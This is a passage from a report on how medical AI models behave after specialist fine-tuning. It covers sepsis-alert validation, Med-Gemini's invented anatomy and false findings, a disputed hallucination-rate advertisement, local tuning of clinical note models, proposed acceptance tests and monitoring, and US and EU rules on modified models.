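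At the alert threshold used, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the alerts, about 12%, were correct, so doctors would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of those 843 patients had already received timely antibiotics. The other 183, whom doctors had not treated in time, made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

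Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can score well on such a test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, especially if, like Epic's, it uses antibiotics as an input. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

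Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said the disagreement was about how to define and time sepsis, and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. But a hospital buys an alert to learn what its doctors don't yet know. The hospital could have found the problem by running the score silently on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis and counting only the alerts that came before treatment.

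The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly elsewhere. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes another follow-up, in which the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

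### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version combines many decision trees, uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and can be trained on a hospital's own records. By August 2025, organisations representing 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

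Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it on local records. The original version, which ran in the background, did worse at every site, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. This time, Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the independent ones.

The table gives results at the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

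| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column matters because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 69.9% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of them, or about 42% of all cases.

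A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of encounters, compared with 6.4% in Oregon). In every 1,000 encounters, MetroHealth would have about 11 correct alerts and 39 false ones, compared with about 38 correct and 112 false in Oregon.

The way researchers count predictions can change the results even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and analysed the same stays in different ways. Doctors did not see the scores.

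| What counts as one prediction | AUROC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score for each stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Scores assessed hour by hour | 0.62 | 24 |
| Hour by hour, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | – |

For a patient with sepsis, the first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out any earlier false alarm. For other patients, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting is meant to spare staff repeated alerts, but an early false alarm can then silence a later correct one.

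### An invented part of the brain

Med-Gemini is closer to the other models in this report, because Google made this family of models by fine-tuning Gemini, its general model, on medical data. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) included a sample report on a head scan in which the model identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an area of tissue killed by a loss of blood supply. They labelled the example correct, but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The term appears to confuse the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions involved in movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

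The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. Bryan Moore, a neurologist outside Google, spotted the mistake. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Google changed the word to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the edit, then restored the original after Moore objected publicly. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its story.

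Corrado and Barral added a caption to *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (2024), in which they call "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data and say the meaning is unchanged. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, told The Verge that the error was "super dangerous", since strokes in the two areas typically need different treatment. Michael Pencina of Duke Health, whom The Verge also interviewed, thought it was more likely to be a hallucination than a typing error.

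If Google's explanation is right, the model learned the mistake from its medical training data, much as models in the experiments by Churina and colleagues learned mistakes from false texts. The model may still have represented the right part of the brain and attached the wrong word to it, so the error would not show that it had lost its sense of what is true. Searching the training reports for the phrase and giving the same scan to the starting model would help show where the error came from.

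Checking every anatomical term against a medical dictionary would have caught "basilar ganglia", but not the more serious errors in the same paper. One radiologist compared Med-Gemini's reports on 92 scans with the originals and judged that 53% would have led to the right care, but only 17% were at least as good as the original. In about half of the cases where only the model's report would have led to the wrong care, the problem was an invented finding, such as a cyst or bleeding around the brain. The medical terms are real, so only someone who looks at the scan can tell that the findings are false.

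The results were worse on normal scans, where 45% of the reports would have led to the right care. The most obvious way to mishandle a normal scan is by reporting an abnormality that isn't there. Most of the scans in the test (65 of 92) were abnormal, so it would understate this problem.

Another error occurred in 2025, when Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, showed MedGemma an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When her question included the patient's age and sex, the model identified the problem. When she asked only "What do you see in the X-ray?", it described a normal chest. The Verge reports this as a single example, which can't establish an error rate, and the two questions differed in information as well as wording. A developer could measure the problem by asking about each image in several ways, with and without the patient's details, and counting how often the diagnosis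 changes.

### An advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. The software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

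The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and concluded that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The release gives no corrected error rate and does not identify the underlying model. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. The case shows that a regulator doubted the evidence for a safety claim, but it does not show that the summaries were often wrong or that medical training had damaged a model.

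The company's method of counting makes the doubt easy to understand. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random and a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged ones. If the second AI misses an error, the physician never sees it, so

measured rate = true rate × share of errors that the second AI flags

If the second AI flags half of the severe errors, their true rate is twice the measured one. The company could find that share by inserting known errors into summaries and counting how many the second AI catches.

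Showing that severe errors occur in only 1 per 100,000 summaries also takes a lot of evidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/100,000, this chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. If a company checked 10,000 summaries with perfect accuracy and found no severe errors, its true rate could be 1 per 100,000, but a rate 20 times higher would produce the same result about 14% of the time.

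The settlement imposed no fine. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces agreed either to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known or potential harmful uses of its products. The terms last five years, though the company may ask to end them after one.

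### Clinical notes from Pakistan

A hospital can also adapt a model to its own records. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested this with 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. Doctors had labelled the notes by hand. The study used four medical language models with 107 to 354 million weights, far smaller than current chat models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on public US notes and another on the Pakistani notes, then tested both copies on both kinds of notes.

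In one task, the models had to find every mention of a medical problem, test or treatment. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a mention or labels one wrongly.

| Model | US-tuned, US notes | US-tuned, Pakistani notes | Locally tuned, Pakistani notes | Locally tuned, US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
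| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A developer who tested only on US notes would have expected a score of about 0.85 in Pakistan but got one between 0.58 and 0.71. Local tuning recovered most of the difference, but the locally tuned models then did badly on US notes. The pattern was the same when the models answered questions about a note. After US tuning, BioBERT's answers scored 0.95 on US notes for overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.38 on Pakistani notes. Its locally tuned copy scored 0.84 on Pakistani notes and 0.43 on US notes.

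The low scores of the locally tuned models on US notes do not show forgetting. Each copy started from the same pretrained model, so the local copies had never learned to label US notes. Measuring forgetting would require tuning a model on US notes, testing it, tuning it further on Pakistani notes and testing it on US notes again. Some of the drop in both directions may also come from the two teams of annotators disagreeing about where a mention begins and ends.

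GPT-3.5, a general model that the researchers did not fine-tune, instead scored higher on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the US ones (0.77). That would make it better on this task than any of the locally tuned medical models, but the comparison may not be fair. GPT-3.5's accuracy and recall are identical in all four labelling tests, which never happens for the other models and suggests that the researchers scored it differently.

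Testing a model on labelled notes from the hospital that will use it exposes the problem. This study used 200 notes, with 60 set aside for testing. A hospital network that uses one model at several sites would need notes from each, because tuning on one hospital's records may not help at another. None of the study's tests measured calibration or abstention, so local tuning could have changed either one unnoticed.

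### Why the cause is hard to identify

Hospitals rarely run a specialist model alongside the model it was fine-tuned from, so when it makes an error, they usually can't tell whether fine-tuning was the cause. All four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues had tuned the sepsis model before using it, so the researchers could not say how it would have performed untuned. They wanted to run the old and new versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

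Evidence from different hospitals can't easily fill the gap. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, within the tuned models' range of 0.82 to 0.92. But the hospitals had different patients and the two teams measured organ damage differently, so this doesn't show that tuning made no difference. The effect of tuning is even harder to assess in clinical products built on language models, because a company may change the prompt, the document search or the filters at the same time as the model.

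A deployed system can also change the records researchers later use to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and both orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used. A false alarm could then count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small there.

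Under-reporting is a larger obstacle for systems that write text. The number of errors that become public depends on much more than the error rate:

reported errors = outputs × error rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose two systems each write 100,000 summaries. The first has an error rate of 1%, and one error in 100 becomes public, which makes 10 reports. The second has an error rate of 0.2%, but its users are more careful, so one error in ten becomes public, which makes 20 reports. The second system has twice as many reports, although it makes a fifth as many errors. If the first were a specialist model and the second its starting model, someone comparing the reports would conclude that fine-tuning had reduced errors when it had increased them.

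Staff may also become less likely to notice a system's errors as it improves. Shah gives the example of software that expands a doctor's shorthand into instructions for patients. After it has correctly turned "ASA" into "aspirin" many times, doctors stop reading the result, and they would miss the one time it expanded the letters into something else.

Even an error that someone notices may not have started with the model. Shah's team found a note in which a person had accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative, and an AI system that read the note repeated the mistake. A reviewer would have had to check the original laboratory report to find the error, because the system's output matched the note.

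## Checks to run when a model is adapted to a specialist field

Based on these findings, developers can decide whether to fine-tune at all, check the training data, run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, and validate the model at the hospital that will use it. After release, they can monitor the model and keep the old version ready. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and some steps have much better support than others.

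### Whether to fine-tune at all

The main alternative to fine-tuning is a general model with retrieval. For each question, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen library, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so retrieval can't cause the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured. If a medical society withdraws a guideline, the hospital can delete it from the library the same day, which is much easier than removing it from a model's weights.

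Retrieval can still mislead a model, since Dies and colleagues found that invented statements in a prompt can shift its judgments of what is true. A bad document in the library might have a similar effect on questions where the search program finds it. Retrieval also helps less when the model lacks a skill, such as reading a scan, than when it lacks a fact.

A developer should therefore fine-tune only if the best available general model, with retrieval, misses a target set in advance. The evidence for this rule is moderate. Jeong and colleagues found limited gains from medical adaptation, but MedGemma was clearly more accurate than Gemma 3. Neither result compares fine-tuning with retrieval, so the developer has to make that comparison on their own task.

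### Checks on the training data

The developer first needs to know what share of the facts in the training data are new to the model. They can estimate this by turning a random sample of these facts into questions and sorting them by Gekhman and colleagues' method. With a sample of 400, the estimate will usually be within about five percentage points of the true share.

The evidence for this check is strong for general knowledge, where several teams found that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. There is less evidence from science. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on undergraduate chemistry questions, and its factual accuracy fell less than it did after training on invented authors. This fits the idea that unfamiliar facts cause much of the harm, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

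No experiment has established a safe share of new facts. A high share is a reason to use a protective method such as self-distillation and to test general knowledge more thoroughly, but not necessarily a reason to stop.

For disputed claims, such as those about treatments on which medical advice has changed, the developer should count the documents on each side. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, models tended to adopt whichever answer appeared more often. If 300 papers recommend a discredited treatment and 100 newer ones reject it, the model may therefore learn the old advice. This evidence is only moderate, because the experiments were small and used general models. Removing papers known to be retracted and correcting known errors are easy precautions.

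The developer should also count the training examples where the right response is to decline, and consider adding some if there are none. Finally, searching the training data for the test questions will show whether a good score could come from memory.

### A frozen set of tests

Before training, the developer fixes the test questions, prompts and scoring, and keeps them out of the training data. The developer then runs the same tests on the original and specialist models. The specialist model tested must be the exact version to be released, because a late step such as blending in the original weights can change the results. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment on invented authors, a blended model lost 19.9 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 13.9 after ordinary fine-tuning.

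| Test | Questions | Measure | Evidence that training can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration in the field | New medical questions, with and without answer options | ECE, Brier score and AUROC | Mixed: Keng and Sun found one overconfident medical model, but other comparisons disagree |
| Calibration outside the field | General facts and common misconceptions | The same three | Moderate: Prashant and colleagues found harm after training on invented facts |
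| Abstention | Complete questions, and copies with a key fact removed | Refusal gap | Moderate: Shi and colleagues found harm, mainly on general questions |
| Invented entities | Made-up drugs and obscure real ones | Difference in how often the model accepts each as real | Strong for training on false documents, unknown for accurate ones |
| General facts | Facts the starting model reliably knows | Facts lost | Strong: several teams found forgetting in different models |

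The fourth test needs obscure real drugs because a model could otherwise pass it by calling every unfamiliar name fictional. For abstention, the option to decline must be worded the same way for both models.

Calibration tests need open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Byun and colleagues found that general models were more overconfident about medical images when they wrote their own answers, so a multiple-choice test could understate the problem in a chatbot. They also warn that ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable for a severely overconfident model. Nearly all its answers fall into the groups close to 100% confidence, which leaves too few in the other groups to measure. Putting the same number of answers in each group avoids this.

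A developer can't rely on test results from another model, even one trained on the same data, or on a single benchmark, which can miss much of the damage. In the experiment on invented authors, Qwen3 4B lost 19.6 points on the MMLU exam benchmark and 9.4 on a test of following instructions, while Llama 3 8B lost 3.6 points on MMLU and 21.7 on the instruction test.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose the frozen set contains 500 unanswerable medical questions, and the starting model declines 300 of them while the specialist model declines 250. Because both models received the same questions, the developer can compare their responses question by question.

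| | Specialist declines | Specialist answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model declines | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Starting model answers | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

Training has cost the model 90 correct abstentions and gained it 40. McNemar's test uses only these 130 questions, since the other 370 don't distinguish the models. If training had no real effect on the overall rate, losses and gains would be about equal, at roughly 65 each. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

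χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 40)² / 130 = 19.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of tests, and a value of 19.2 or higher in about one test in 86,000, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result doesn't show whether the loss is tolerable. Abstention has fallen by 50 questions in 500, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 to 14.4. Under a cautious rule, the developer releases the specialist model only if the whole interval lies below a margin set before the test. With a margin of 5 points, the model clearly fails. With a margin of 15, it passes, even though the loss is statistically significant. With a margin of 10, the test can't settle whether the true loss is tolerable, so the developer doesn't release the model.

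A small test can miss the same loss. If the developer had used 50 questions and found nine losses and four gains, the statistic would have been 25/13, or 1.9, which could easily be chance. A developer who treated "not significant" as a pass would have approved the model. Under the margin rule, the model would fail for lack of evidence.

The margin depends on how the answers will be used, so statistics can't determine it. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a month and 200 are unanswerable. If the test results carry over, the starting model would answer 80 of those and the specialist 100. If the specialist is also five points more accurate on the other 9,800, it would give 490 more right answers. Whether that gain justifies 20 more unfounded answers is a clinical judgement. The trade might be acceptable if a pharmacist checks the answers as drafts, but not if patients use them to choose a dose.

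The developer also needs the abstention rate on answerable questions. If it falls from 10% to 4%, the refusal gap falls from 50 points to 46, so the specialist model has become much readier to answer both answerable and unanswerable questions but only slightly worse at telling them apart. Lowering the threshold for withholding answers might recover much of the loss.

### Probes as a diagnostic tool

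Probes are optional because nobody has validated one as a release test for medical models. Their scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to damage, such as a switch to questions from a different exam.

A probe is more useful for choosing a repair after a model fails a behavioural test. The developer can try the starting model's probe on the specialist model and also fit a new one. If either probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the information is probably still present, and a repair such as restoring neurons or training on examples of declining to answer may be enough. If both fail on questions that the original probe separated well in the starting model, it is safer to go back to that model and change the training data.

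The evidence for this use of probes comes mainly from Shi and colleagues' work on a general model, so it is suggestive at best. A good probe score should never outweigh a failed behavioural test, because patients receive the model's answers, not its hidden states.

### Validation and monitoring at the hospital

A model that passes the developer's tests still has to work on local patients and records. The hospital can run it for a few weeks without showing staff its output, and have clinicians label a sample of cases. Of all the steps, this one has the best support from practice. Epic's first sepsis model and the models tuned on US notes both did worse at new sites. Neither case involved a modern chat model, but differences between hospitals can affect any model. The hospital can use the same labelled cases to refit any rescaling of the model's confidence.

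After launch, the hospital needs a rule for when to go back to the old version. Staff reports miss too many errors to base that rule on, so a clinician should review a random sample of the model's answers.

Suppose 2% of answers contained a serious error during validation. Each week a clinician checks 200 answers, and the hospital restores the previous version if ten or more contain a serious error. At the original error rate, the clinician would expect four such answers and would find ten or more in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate rose to 6%, the clinician would find ten or more in about three weeks out of four. A smaller rise would take longer to detect. The hospital could also suspend the model after a single error that could have killed a patient.

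The hospital can go back to the old model only if it has kept that model, its prompt and its document library. The developer should also rerun the frozen tests whenever the model, prompt or library changes, because a supplier's update can alter a model's behaviour as much as fine-tuning does.

### US rules on modified devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially alters the intended use. The software examples include changes that introduce a risk of significant harm or significantly affect clinical performance.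 Fine-tuning is not among them, so the manufacturer has to judge whether a retrained model needs a new 510(k).

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes changes in advance and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps this structure.

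The 2024 edition recommends a procedure much like the acceptance test. The manufacturer sets the criteria beforehand and does not make a change that fails them, unless the failure turns out to have an unrelated cause. In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer that retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms has to show that it succeeded while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, within a preset margin of the original device's. The FDA also recommends testing on data from several sites that did not supply the training data, and asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for rolling back an update.

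Another recommendation is to compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, to guard against slow decline. If a drop of up to 3 points is allowed and each of five updates lowers abstention by 2 points, every update passes when compared with the version before it, but the last is 10 points below the original. When compared with the original, the second update would already fail because it is 4 points lower.

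Under the recommendations on performance evaluation, manufacturers choose their own measures but should explain how they will make sure that a gain in one area does not cause an unacceptable loss in another. A manufacturer could apply this to accuracy and abstention, but does not have to. The recommendations do not include a calibration or abstention test, and the guidance is not binding.

These rules have hardly applied to medical language models so far. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, so it does not require testing of calibration or abstention either.

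The FDA is considering a scheme that ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device and not just the general model inside it, so good results for a starting model would not cover a specialist version. The agency also asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to a supplier's model updates, and whether close monitoring after launch could justify accepting more uncertainty before it.

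The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington says formal policy could take several months or years.

### EU rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

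Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that fine-tuned a general chatbot and put it into service for diagnosis could therefore become a provider. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2, 2028.

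The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

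Few medical models come close to that threshold. Training on three billion extra tokens, as BioMistral did, would take about 0.02% of the computing power used to pretrain a model on 15 trillion tokens. Computing power is also a poor guide to damage, since Prashant and colleagues caused damage with only 200 author profiles.

Neither set of EU rules specifically requires calibration or abstention tests. The high-risk rules require an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and a provider could report calibration as part of its evidence. A developer in either the US or the EU could therefore follow the rules on modified models without measuring calibration or abstention, both of which fine-tuning may damage.

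### The case against heavy checking

Checks cost money, and the delay they cause can harm patients if the new model is better than the old one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It also says the framework could err in either direction, so it is not arguing against testing itself.

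Small hospitals have a stronger complaint, because many have no one who can fit a probe or run a statistical comparison. If regulators demanded the whole procedure from every hospital, some would give up on useful software and others would fill in the forms without running the checks.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a sound model, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who expects false alarms may start to dismiss real failures.

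Hospitals don't have to bear most of the cost, because the developer can run the frozen tests once and give the results to every customer. Running 3,000 questions on two models, at 500 tokens per question, takes three million tokens, a thousandth of what BioMistral's developers used for training. The main expense is paying experts to write and check the questions, but the developer can reuse the questions as long as they stay out of the training data.

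The hospital's own part of the work is harder to reduce. If a clinician needs ten minutes to label a case, 200 cases take about 33 hours. Small hospitals with similar patients and records could divide the labeling, but each would still need to check some of its own cases. A hospital that doesn't have time even for that could limit the model to drafts that staff check against the record.

Developers can limit false alarms by deciding in advance which few tests can block a release and treating failures on the others as reasons to look more closely. For a chatbot that advises patients, the tests for abstention and invented drugs should be able to block a release. For software that drafts appointment letters, the full procedure isn't worth the effort, and a check of names, dates and instructions is enough. The objection to probes is correct for now, and a regulator that made them compulsory would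 be requiring a number that nobody yet knows how to interpret in a medical model.
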